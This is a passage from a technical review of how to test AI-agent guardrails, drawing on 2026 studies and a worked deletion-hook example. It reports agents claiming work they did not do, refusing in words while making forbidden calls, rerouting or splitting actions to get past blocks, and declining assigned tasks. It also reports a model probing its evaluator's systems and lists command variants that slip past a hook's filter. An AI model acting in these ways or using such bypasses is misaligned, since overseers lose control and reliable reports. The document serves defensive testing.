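When an agent searched for records, the proxy added the policy's restriction to the agent's query and sent the combined query to the simulated backend. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the backend evaluated the combined query incorrectly. It applied too broad a filter in 65 of them and lost the sort order in the other 51. Losing the sort order can change which records appear on a page of limited length.

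Under the formal model, the part that connects the proxy to a backend must deny the query if it can't guarantee that both conditions will apply. The conformance tests did not cover the path on which the backend failed, so the guardrail passed them even though the assembled system broke this rule.

The fault doesn't seem to have affected the main result. Without the 116 trials, the estimated reduction in trace failures is 40.5 points instead of 41.2. No protected data entered the context in any guarded trial of the main comparison, possibly because the proxy also filters the records that come back. A guardrail that relied on the narrowed query alone could have let the extra records through.

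The experiments are also limited because the researchers never connected the guardrail to a live Jira or ServiceNow system. They wrote the connections from the vendors' published descriptions, and the simulated backends omit complications such as rich text and nested records. A real backend may interpret a combined query differently from the proxy. This is a practical concern, since even a backend built for the experiment misinterpreted some queries in the 116 trials.

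The released proxy is also simpler than Redpanda's production version, which works with MCP and can resume a call after a person approves it. Millstone and colleagues label which features they released, which they tested only artificially, and which they describe from production. None of their results come from the production system.

### The cost of blocking

A guardrail can prevent every attack by blocking everything, so an experiment also has to measure whether legitimate work still gets through. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured both for a guardrail whose policies are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The paper also proves that the guardrail's decision procedure always matches the policy's logical meaning. A call goes through only if a rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it, and no check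 ends in an error. The last condition rules out fail-open handling like that in Gemini CLI, which treated failed checks as permission.

The first experiment used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. Without LeanGuard, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect in 1,390 conversations, and with it none did. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard explained its denials, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when LeanGuard only stated that the call had not run.

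The zero was guaranteed, because the researchers identified forbidden calls with the same rules that LeanGuard enforces. They also had a language model judge the conversations against the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and explanations. An audit of the 88 conversations behind the 6.5% figure found mistakes by the judge, but also requirements missing from the Lean policy and customer confirmations that the test system had generated incorrectly.

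LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across its two groups of trials, but that count is a poor measure of the harm it prevented, because many of the calls would have failed anyway. When the researchers replayed the unguarded conversations through LeanGuard's rules, the largest group the rules would have stopped was 312 invalid calls, such as calls to tools the agent did not have. None of these had changed anything.

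LeanGuard interfered with legitimate work much more on DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to misuse agents in business applications. Direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, succeeded in 57.9% of cases without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In this experiment LeanGuard had permission only to read data, so it also stopped legitimate bookings, trades and case notes. In travel, finance and legal work, it reduced the success rates of both direct attacks and legitimate tasks to 0%.

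LeanGuard interfered much less with the telephone company's tasks, which rarely require changes to records. Agents completed 75.3% of them with LeanGuard and 75.1% without it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A single wrong denial can also have large consequences. About half of the legitimate tasks that agents completed only without LeanGuard were medical tasks in which it had refused to let the agent register the patient.

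LeanGuard blocks any call whose effect it can't predict from its description of the tool. It blocked 5,792 such calls on DTap, almost half of them general shell commands. It would protect Ana's archive, but it would probably also stop many commands she wants her agent to run.

LeanGuard also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user. Among attacks judged only on the agent's reply, such as a request for passport details under a false pretext, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. LeanGuard let through no call that changed anything in any of the 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it. A test that checked only for forbidden changes would have counted all 289 as successes for the guardrail.

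### Permitted tools, forbidden arguments

Many policies restrict how an agent may use a tool without forbidding the tool itself. For example, an agent might be allowed to transfer money, but only up to $500 at a time. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test set in which every violation uses a permitted tool. Each violation lies in the arguments (such as an amount over the limit), the records involved (such as someone else's) or the circumstances (such as a missing second approval).

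The set contains 1,374 test episodes, half of them violations. A guardrail that checked only tool names would allow every violation, and a test suite that varied only tool names would never expose that weakness. The equivalent test for Ana's hook includes deletions both inside and outside the project, because `rm` itself is permitted.

To obtain realistic cases, researchers at Amazon's AWS AI Labs let an agent propose tool calls without seeing the policy. They ran the calls in resettable environments, recorded the results and had people review the labels. When the agent had the policy in its prompt, violating calls still ran in 13–15% of the episodes designed to cause them. With a separate model trained to judge calls, the figure was about 8%, but that model also blocked 6–7% of the harmless episodes.

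Before training, that model flagged 97% of the violating calls in the main test set, but a violation still went through in 20% of the corresponding episodes. This happened because its verdict was often to verify the call, and only its strongest verdict, "block", stopped a call. A test that counted every warning as a success would therefore have overstated how well the model prevented violations.

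Guardrails can respond differently to the same action depending on how it is written. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes an experiment called ToolRosetta, which presented the same action either as a call in program code or as a shell command. On one benchmark, four of five specialised guards had false-alarm rates 21 to 47 percentage points higher for shell commands.

### At the tool call or in the operating system

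A guardrail that inspects tool calls can check what the agent requests, but not everything a program does once the host starts it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves enforcement into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files and the network. It can also track events over time, so it can enforce a rule such as "run the tests before committing code".

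One experiment compared ActPlane with three guardrails that work at the tool call, using 38 rules from real software projects. Each rule was tested on two recorded sessions that complied with it and three that violated it, 190 sessions in all. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, and the other three guardrails detected 34–40%. All four performed similarly when the tool call itself contained the forbidden operation. The difference arose mainly when a program started by the tool call carried out the operation.

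The researchers' main score also depends on what the agent does next. It counts a violation as handled if the agent goes on to comply, and a harmless session as handled if the guardrail doesn't disrupt it. ActPlane scored 75.8%, and the tool-call guardrails scored 45–49%. A version of ActPlane that blocked actions without explaining why detected almost as many violations as the full version but scored 53.7%, because agents seldom corrected themselves after an unexplained denial.

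A second experiment used a working agent, OpenHands, on 361 workplace tasks that each called for something unsafe. The agent ran in isolated containers with real services such as GitLab, which stores software projects, and a separate program checked the final state of the workspace. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely. ActPlane prevented 78 of these outcomes. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it.

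Some of the missed harm was in chat messages or file contents, which ActPlane does not evaluate. In other cases, the harm occurred inside one of the services. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these cases, but the agent caused the harm through a path that ActPlane did not monitor. Enforcement in the operating system covers more paths than enforcement at the tool call, but this experiment shows that it doesn't guarantee complete mediation.

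### What a formal guarantee leaves to be checked

Formal proofs about guardrails usually assume complete mediation, as do those for FORGE, a guardrail first described in February 2026. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) expresses FORGE's policies in Datalog, a language of logical rules. FORGE records which messages and results may have influenced each action, so it can allow an email based on a public document but deny one that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file.

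Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that two conditions hold:

```
complete mediation  and  faithful observation   ⇒   no denied action runs
```

Faithful observation means that the facts FORGE uses describe the action and its history correctly. Both conditions depend on developers attaching FORGE's code to every point in the host where relevant actions and events occur. The guarantee doesn't cover behaviour outside those points. It also applies only to the policy as written, so it doesn't help if the policy omits a dangerous action.

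LeanGuard's guarantee depends on much the same two conditions, and Millstone and colleagues likewise make no claim about routes around their proxy. The proofs are still useful because they remove doubt about the guardrail's decisions, but they don't show whether a particular installation meets the conditions. Many of the failures in Claude Code and Cursor were failures to meet them.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks that sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent merely attempts the harmful call. By that standard, 0.9% of attacks succeeded against FORGE with one of its policies and an extra reminder of the user's request. The figure was 0.2% when the researchers no longer counted attacks as successful if FORGE had blocked the harmful calls. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not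 check in this setup. Agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks with FORGE and the reminder, compared with 83.7% with the reminder alone.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measures whether an agent's actions pass through its guardrail. It lists 15 paths by which those actions can take effect and eight ways of placing a guardrail. Its program runs a fixed set of actions and compares the guardrail's log with the operating system kernel's record. The program then classifies each action as checked by the guardrail, bypassing it, or prevented by something else.

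The runs confirmed what the researchers had predicted from each guardrail's position. For instance, a gateway in front of remote tool servers checks only the calls that pass through it. But the actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 are based on analysis. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* instead assumes that a guardrail is on the path and examines whether guardrails at different positions make the same decision.

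### How much of the real system did each experiment include?

Two smaller efforts used real hosts. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports tests of a gateway that checks who is behind each request. A live model attempted a dangerous call in four cases, and the gateway blocked all four. In a separate test with an installed OpenClaw agent, the gateway denied a shell command from a user without the necessary role. The author did not let a destructive action run against an unprotected machine.

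The same paper describes a conformance checker that inspects the configuration as well as the gateway. The checker reported a failure when built-in tools that overlapped with the guarded ones were still on. A conformance test can therefore catch an unguarded path if its developers know to look for it.

Palumbo and colleagues also tried FORGE in OpenClaw and in Copilot Chat, the coding assistant in the editor VS Code. In Copilot Chat, FORGE blocked code uploads until security scans had covered every recent edit.

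The table ranks the experiments by how much of a real system they included, with the most realistic first. The order involves some judgement and does not reflect how large the experiments were or how carefully they were done.

| Experiment | Real parts | Simulated or missing parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Zheng and colleagues, workplace tasks | Agent, host, kernel enforcement, services and a check of the final state | Artificial tasks in test containers |
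| 2. Toyoda and colleagues | Two hosts, existing guardrails and kernel records | A fixed set of actions on four of 15 paths |
| 3. Palumbo and colleagues, case studies | Two hosts in everyday use | No large-scale comparison |
| 3. *aiAuthZ* | A live gateway and one OpenClaw installation | Very few attempts and no full destructive test |
| 4. Millstone and colleagues | Live models and the released proxy | Jira and ServiceNow |
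| 4. Sankar and colleagues | Live models and the guardrail | Customers, their confirmations and business systems |
| 5. Shang and colleagues | The guardrail's decisions | A live agent, because the guardrail judged recorded calls |

The experiment by Millstone and colleagues ranks only fourth, although it compares outcomes most thoroughly. Simulated backends made this possible by letting the researchers give every trial the same records and see every change. The workplace experiment with ActPlane had less of this control but revealed effects inside real services, which a simplified backend might not have reproduced.

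In all of these experiments, the people who installed and connected the guardrail knew it well, so the results don't show how often a guardrail fails to load or start on an ordinary user's machine.

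## How do you test live that a guardrail blocks?

A live test of a guardrail needs an action that does no harm if the guardrail fails. The action must also be one that would succeed without the guardrail, because otherwise its failure wouldn't show that the guardrail blocked it.

### A harmless action to block

In the early 1990s, users of antivirus software needed a safe way to test whether their scanner was working, because infecting an office computer with a real virus was too dangerous. *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006), by the European antivirus research institute EICAR, compares this to setting fire to the dustbin to test a smoke detector. EICAR published a harmless 68-character file that most scanners treat as a virus. If the file runs, it only prints a message.

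Detecting this file shows that a scanner is installed and "awake", but not that it is configured properly or detects any real virus, according to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) by AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for such tests. Scanners recognise the file by its exact characters, while they find much real malware by analysing its behaviour.

This special treatment once helped an attacker whose computer worm began with the same 68 characters, because many scanners mistook the worm for the test file. EICAR and the antivirus companies then tightened the test file's definition.

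To test an agent guardrail under conditions closer to the real danger, Ana can create a worthless folder with a random name outside her project and have the agent try to delete it with the same command that would delete her archive. The hook should rely on its ordinary rule. If it had a special rule for the test folder, a pass would show only that the special rule works.

### Four runs in a disposable environment

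A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Build a container or virtual machine with the same versions of the host, the hook and its helper programs as Ana's laptop. Leave out real data and passwords, and block all network access except to the model service.
2. Create the folders `/home/ana/marker-7f3a`, outside the project, and `/home/ana/shop/marker-7f3a`, inside it. Put a file of random text in each. Outside the container, store each file's checksum, a short value that changes if the contents change.
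3. Let `rm` run without a permission prompt, and switch off the sandbox and anything else that could stop the deletion.
4. Have the agent run `rm -rf` on the outside folder. After the session ends, check whether the file is still in place with the same checksum.
5. Rebuild the container and repeat step 4 with the inside folder, which the hook should let the agent delete.
6. Repeat both runs with the hook removed from the settings and nothing else changed.

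A working hook produces these results:

| | Folder inside the project | Folder outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Hook on | Gone | Intact |
| Hook off | Gone | Gone |

The runs without the hook serve the same purpose as the first round of the Kubernetes network tests. They show that the deletion succeeds when nothing blocks it. If the outside folder survives even without the hook, something else is protecting it, and the test can't show whether the hook blocks the deletion.

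The inside folder shows whether the hook still allows legitimate work. In an experiment from *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a rule allowed uploads only if they exactly matched an approved message. It stopped two attempts to leak a secret, but it also stopped both legitimate status reports because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. A more tolerant version let both reports through and still stopped both leaks.

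An allowed case can also expose a guardrail that blocks because it is broken. Another guardrail in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* used a language model to judge suspicious calls, but limited its reply to 256 tokens (short pieces of text). Of the 18 calls that reached the judge, 12 produced a reply the guardrail could not parse, so it failed closed and blocked them. Counting only blocked calls would have given 18 successes. The researchers left the 12 affected runs unscored.

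Once the hook passes on its own, Ana can switch the other protections back on and repeat the runs. This tests the configuration she will use, but if the folder survives, she can no longer tell from that alone which protection saved it.

### Checking the effect

The tester has to check the folder itself or, for an upload, a local server that records what arrives. The guardrail's log can show that it denied a call, but the agent may have caused the same effect with another call. The agent's own account is also unreliable. When the strict upload rule refused all four uploads, the agent claimed each time that it had published the report.

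The check also has to come some time after the denial, because an agent can keep working after it is blocked. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) followed agents after a guardrail had blocked a privileged action. In 12 of 13 cases where the blocked action was unauthorised, the agent later completed an authorised version of it. In the nine cases where the guardrail had wrongly blocked an authorised action, the agent never achieved the authorised result. An agent could similarly go on to delete Ana's test folder by another route.

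In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate he built that accepted an agent's code changes only with evidence of passing tests. One change crashed nearly every page of his web application once the page had loaded, but the end-to-end tests passed because they checked the page while it still showed the loading screen. He later added a check that fails the test if the page reports an uncaught error.

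Even a well-timed check can miss an effect. In one experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the detector missed three leaks because the agent had encoded the secret in a form the detector did not recognise. Two of the leaks occurred with a guardrail in place, so the original results overstated how well that guardrail worked. Ana's script compares checksums at the original location so that it can also detect if the agent empties the file or moves the folder instead of deleting it. She can test the script by making each of these changes by hand.

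Testing software can also produce an effect that didn't happen in the agent's original run. The benchmark used in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) scored an agent by replaying its recorded actions in a fresh copy of the system. That copy had no guardrail, so a call that the guardrail had blocked could succeed during the replay. The researchers had to remove blocked calls from the record before replaying it.

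### Why did the action not happen?

A surviving folder is evidence about the hook only if the test created a demand, and a test can easily fail to do so.

In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) give an example from their own software. They exposed an agent to six web pages with hidden malicious instructions, and no harmful action took effect in any of three runs. But the model never attempted one, so the guardrail had nothing to block.

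Their main experiment avoided this problem by counting attempts separately from effects. It tested a check that prevents an agent from changing its own limits, such as where it may write files. A script first confirmed, without a model, that each forbidden change would succeed if the check were absent. The researchers then recorded attempts from the arguments that reached the tool and effects from the saved settings file. The evidence for blocking comes from the 65 of 167 cases in which a model attempted a forbidden change with the check in place. None of those changes took effect.

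*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) describes a similar difficulty. A coding agent had wiped unsaved notes with a destructive Git command, and Aliabadi added a guardrail afterwards. He later replayed the task with a newer model, three times with the guardrail and three times without it. The model never tried the command, so he could not tell whether the guardrail still worked or was still needed.

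The model may behave differently without the guardrail, so an unguarded run does not show exactly what would have happened in the guarded one. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) used a simulated bank that limited transfers to $1,000 each. For one type of request, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the bank blocked them, but completed them in 41% when the bank let them through.

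In one example, the model tried to send $2,000 at once in the blocking version and split it into two transfers that each looked permitted in the other version. The rules also prohibited splitting, but a guardrail that checked only the size of each transfer would have allowed both transfers.

The tool itself may also reject the action. Reddy and colleagues distinguish tools that enforce a policy from tools that carry out any well-formed request. In their simulated airline, the cancellation tool cancels a booking even if the airline's written policy forbids it. With a small OpenAI model as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool returning an error.

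Adding four checks before the airline's tools ran raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules, such checks added little. In a live test in that shop, you could easily mistake a tool's refusal for a guardrail's.

Antivirus testers have the same problem. According to a diary entry from SANS, a security training organisation, downloads of the EICAR file often fail in companies because a network scanner blocks them before they reach the computer. The entry's author wrote a small program that creates the file directly on the disk. Many scanners later began to block that program as malware, so the test again stopped before the step it was meant to check.

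For Ana's test, the record of tool calls and the run without the hook together separate the main explanations:

| Why the outside folder survived | What the record shows | Result with the hook off |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not propose the deletion | No matching tool call | Depends on whether the model proposes it this time |
| The tool or another protection refused | A tool call and an error from that source | Intact |
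| The hook broke and failed closed | A tool call and an error about the hook | Gone |
| The hook denied the deletion | A tool call and the hook's stated reason | Gone |

### A model that always proposes the action

The tester can remove the uncertainty about the model by replacing it with a short program. Some hosts let users set the address of the model service, so the tester can direct the host to a local program that answers in the same format:

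```
Host's first request   →  tool call: Bash, "rm -rf /home/ana/marker-7f3a"
Host's next request    →  save the tool result, then reply "Finished"
```

This scripted model is a test double, but the host, the hook, the command and the folder are all real. The model requests the command in every run, so it cannot be the cause if the folder still exists after a run with the hook off. The host's next request to the model contains the outcome of the tool call, which shows the tester whether the hook's reason for the denial was returned.

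A scripted model also cannot suspect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, as a real model might.

Saving the host's requests can reveal other faults in the test. When Hossain and Mahmud recorded these requests, they found an error that the transcripts had not shown. Their software placed the user's message after the tool calls made in response to it, and in 23 of 36 replies, one model wrote that the change had been made before the user asked for it.

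A scripted model does not try another route after a denial, so some runs still need a real model. For these runs, Ana should first remove any rule against the deletion from the prompt, because such a rule can keep the model from proposing the deletion, and then the guardrail has nothing to block. In Hossain and Mahmud's study, a prompt that listed the protected settings reduced forbidden attempts from 17 of 36 cases to none when the user's request named the same settings.

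The wording of the request also affects how often the guardrail has something to block. With the guardrail in place, the main model attempted a forbidden change in 23 of 36 cases when the user asked for it by name, but in 3 of 36 when the user described only the desired outcome. Requests of the second kind are closer to how such actions arise in ordinary work.

### Models that refuse in words and act anyway

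Several 2026 experiments show that a tester who uses a real model cannot safely assume from a written refusal that the model did not propose the action.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and law, and asked them to do forbidden things. Fixed rules identified forbidden tool calls, and a pattern matcher checked the final reply for a refusal. Removing errors and duplicates left 17,420 runs, including some with legitimate requests.

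All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in words. This happened 219 times even when the prompt stressed safety. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call.

A model in this experiment may have looked up the data and only then decided not to share it. A guardrail meant to prevent the lookup would still have needed to block it.

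The same experiment compared runs with no guardrail, a guardrail that only recorded violations, and one that blocked them. Recording had no significant effect on the models' behaviour, so a tester can use a recording-only guardrail to count attempted violations. Blocking did not detectably reduce the attempts either, though the study could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points.

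In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it but still made calls for four production secrets. Its stated reason was that it would "let the access controls handle" whether the user had permission. The guardrail blocked the calls, which would otherwise have gone through.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on a benchmark of 2,304 prompts. Each request appeared in three versions, one as ordinary chat and two with tools available. In the standard version with tools, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The versions with tools also specified which tool to use, so the difference may partly come from the wording.

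Command R, the model with the lowest rate, made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A guardrail tested with this model would have few calls to block, so a low number of harmful effects would be little evidence that the guardrail works.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven small open-weight models on 296 harmful requests and let them fetch a web page to help with each one. In 33.6% of the calls that fetched a page, the model also wrote a refusal. These calls are less serious than a deletion because fetching a page does no damage by itself.

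Mistral-7B showed the opposite mismatch. It fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2%, mostly based on its training. A guardrail on the web tool would not have stopped most of those answers.

The rates differ widely between models, and newer models may behave differently. Reading the replies alone would not have revealed the mismatches in any of these experiments, so a live test has to record the tool calls and check the effects separately.

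### Breaking the guardrail on purpose

The four runs show that a healthy hook blocks. Fault injection, which means causing a failure deliberately, shows what happens when the hook is not healthy. Ana can keep the scripted model and introduce one fault at a time. With `onFailure: "block"` set in Claude Code, she should find the following:

| Fault | How to cause it | Outside folder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
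| The script is missing | Rename it | Intact |
| The reply is malformed | Use a script that prints half a JSON object and ends with code 0 | Intact |
| The script is too slow | Set its time limit to 5 seconds and make it wait for 30 | Intact |
| A helper program is missing | Remove `jq` | Gone, because the script ends normally without a decision |

Under the default setting, the folder would disappear in all four cases. The inside folder should also survive the first three faults, because a hook that fails closed blocks both deletions. After each fault, Ana should restore the hook and repeat the normal runs, in case her repair was incomplete.

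The missing `jq` program shows why tests should include faults that produce no error. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested an agent with such faults by intercepting each tool's result and replacing it with an empty or incomplete one, while the status code still indicated success. Testers can do the same to a guardrail that depends on another service, for example by returning an empty list of rules from its database. If the guardrail then allows everything, the host receives no error that would reveal the failure.

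Fault tests are useful even for guardrails that researchers have measured carefully. The checks that Reddy and colleagues added to the airline fail open, so the results apply only while the checks are working, not when they crash.

### Other paths and later versions

Each path needs its own test. EICAR also provides its test file inside a zip archive and inside an archive within an archive, so users can see how many layers their scanner checks. An AMTSO web page starts downloading the file as soon as someone opens the page. If the file arrives, the protection against unwanted downloads is not working properly, even if the scanner finds the same file on disk.

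With a scripted model, Ana can test another path by changing the proposed tool call:

```
Bash:       rm -r -f /home/ana/marker-7f3a
Bash:       cd /home/ana && rm -rf marker-7f3a
Bash:       python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/ana/marker-7f3a')"
Monitor:    rm -rf /home/ana/marker-7f3a
Sub-agent:  rm -rf /home/ana/marker-7f3a
```

Each line also needs a run with the hook off. For example, if Python is missing from the container, the third deletion fails for a reason unrelated to protection. With Python installed, it should succeed even with the hook on, because the hook's filter skips it. Ana can then add the sandbox and repeat the test.

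A small variation in a command can affect whether a guardrail blocks it as much as a change of tool can. Aliabadi's guardrail blocked `git reset --hard` but missed it when the agent put another option before `reset`. It also blocked a harmless document edit because the agent's command quoted a forbidden one. Live tests therefore need some variety in both the forbidden and the allowed actions.

All of these tests need repeating after an update to the host, the hook, its settings or a helper program. Changing the model is a reason to repeat the runs that use a real model, because the new one may propose different actions or respond differently to a denial.

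Old tests can also stop working because their stored data is out of date. In Aliabadi's replays, the agent compared deadlines in an old copy of his files with the current date, decided they were urgent, and so declined the assigned task in 7 of 30 runs. The failure he was looking for did not occur in those 7 runs, but they tested nothing because the agent had declined the task.

### Tests generated from a written requirement

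Someone who lists paths from memory may miss some. In June 2026, Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source tool that generates tests from an organisation's own policies. *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how the tool converts requirements written in ordinary language into tests that can run on any agent.

ASSERT divides a requirement into types of behaviour, generates conversations that should provoke each type, and runs them against the live agent. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, to record the model's calls, the tool calls and their order. An automated judge then assesses each recording against the requirement.

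Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applies ASSERT to a demonstration agent for bank support. The requirement was that nobody may read or change sensitive customers' data without verified authorisation. The agent had a correct and tested guardrail for deposit accounts, but the developers later added services for loans, brokerage accounts and client records, and none of these called the guardrail. ASSERT found the gap by varying the type of account.

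Microsoft then ran the same 72 test prompts on three versions of the agent. The original violated the requirement in 8% of cases, a version with a stricter prompt in 6%, and a version with one rule for all the services in 0%. None of the three refused legitimate requests. The test cases were synthetic, and the original agent violated the requirement in only about six of them, so the 0% result is based on few cases where the rule was needed.

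A second test, with 120 cases, concerned users who pressured the agent by claiming authority they had not proved. A stricter prompt and a separate classifier each eliminated the violations. However, the agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate requests with the stricter prompt, compared with 27% for both the classifier and the original agent. If the test had included only forbidden requests, the prompt and the classifier would have scored the same.

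ASSERT can find unguarded paths that a tester would not have listed. But its judgements depend on recordings, which cover only the parts of the software that send data to them. Where the damage could be serious, the tester can run ASSERT's conversations in a disposable environment and also check the final state directly.

### Cost, unreliable results and risk

Individual runs are cheap. Aliabadi's 30 sessions took 10 minutes and used about $3.55 worth of model calls. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 for roughly 17,500 shorter runs with simulated tools. A scripted model costs nothing to call. Most of the expense is in building a realistic environment and keeping it up to date.

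Using a real model makes test results less reliable. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, the agent without the added checks succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 8% of the tasks. The same test can therefore lead the agent to attempt an action the guardrail should block in one run but not in another.

It helps to record each run as blocked, not blocked or inconclusive. A run is inconclusive if the model never proposed the action, the session crashed or the final state is unknown. The tester can repeat inconclusive runs but should not count them as passes. If the forbidden folder disappears, the tester should investigate, even if the next run passes.

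Live tests carry some risk because a capable agent may do more than the test requires. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's own systems by writing and running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Before a run with a real model, the tester should confirm that the container can reach nothing except the model service. With a scripted model inside the container, the tester can disconnect the network completely.

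These costs are a reason to keep the cheaper tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a pyramid of tests for agents, much like Wacker's mix for ordinary software, with fast tests of individual tools at the bottom. For Ana's hook, the work could divide like this:

| Test | When to run it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Sample requests to the script | After every change to the script | Wrong decisions and badly formed replies |
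| Four runs with a scripted model | After every change to the hook, settings or host | A hook that does not load, start or block |
| Deliberate faults and other paths, with a scripted model | After every host update, and regularly | Fail-open behaviour and unguarded paths |
| Runs with a real model | Before first use and after a model change | What the agent does after a denial |

The live runs can also improve the tests of the script. Ana can save the exact message the host sends to the hook and use it as a sample request in place of one she typed herself. Her test would then include any invisible character like the one that defeated the Cursor user's hook. She needs to save a new message after each host update, or the sample will gradually stop matching what the host sends.

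## How much confidence do the test results justify?

Suppose Ana's hook has answered 400 sample requests correctly and protected the test folder in every live run. She can't estimate how likely it is to stop the next forbidden deletion by simply adding the two sets of results together, because they measure different parts of the chain.

### The chance of blocking one demand

A guardrail blocks a demand only if all six links hold. The chance of this is a product, in which each factor is the chance that one link holds given that the earlier ones did. The vertical bar means "given":

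```
P(block) = P(loaded) × P(called | loaded) × P(started | called)
           × P(denies | started) × P(host obeys | denies)
           × P(no effect | host obeys)
```

If every factor were 99%, for example, the guardrail would block about 94% of demands. Because the factors are multiplied together, the result can never be larger than the smallest one.

Engineers use similar arithmetic for industrial safety systems. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes an automatic shutdown system that fails if its sensor, controller or valve fails. If these failures are rare and independent, the system's chance of failure is roughly the sum of the three parts' chances. The product above is valid even if the links are not independent, because each factor already takes the earlier links into account.

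Ana's 400 sample requests test only the fourth factor, the decision to deny. If they were a random sample of the forbidden commands her agent will propose, 400 correct denials would put the script's error rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. But if she wrote them all herself, using full paths and the spelling `rm -rf`, they provide little evidence of how the script handles `rm -r -f` or `../archive`. The other five factors remain unknown in either case. In the session described in issue 81458, the hooks reportedly never started, so the third factor and the whole product were zero.

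*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour, and the only thing varied was whether the host stopped the agent after a flag or just logged it. Attacks succeeded in 48.3% of cases with logging and 10.8% with stopping. With stopping, the rate was 2% or less for five closed models, and the remaining successes came from open-weight models whose flags never triggered a halt. A test of the monitor's flags alone could not have distinguished the two settings.

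The paper models detection and enforcement as separate probabilities. Its model predicted success rates near 100% and 29%, which correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

### What a series of clean runs supports

A live test covers the whole product at once. Suppose the guardrail fails on a share *p* of demands, and each run is an independent demand. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean series, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

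```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good once *n* is above 30 or so.

| Independent demands, all blocked | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1% or higher, 299 runs in a row would pass less than 5% of the time. The chance that the rate is below 1% also depends on what Ana knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. The 1% figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate could be far lower.

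Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In a guardrail test, a script that overlooks a moved or emptied folder would count a failure as a success, and the formula cannot correct for that.

Only demands count towards *n*. In Hossain and Mahmud's main experiment, the 65 blocked attempts give an upper limit of 4.5% if they were independent. Counting all 167 cases, including those without an attempt, would give 1.8%, which is too favourable. For example, if a real model proposes the forbidden deletion in 60% of runs, Ana needs about 500 runs to get 299 demands.

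If one run fails and Ana leaves the hook as it is, the requirement for the same 1% limit rises from 299 runs to 473. If she repairs the hook, it is a different hook, and the earlier passes may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. The cautious approach is to restart the count from zero after a repair.

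### Faults that repetition cannot find

The formula assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to fail, but many of the documented guardrail failures were not random. For example, a hook whose script path breaks at a space fails every time, so one live run finds the fault and 298 more add nothing. Repeating a successful run on Ana's laptop also doesn't show whether the guardrail works on a colleague's Windows machine.

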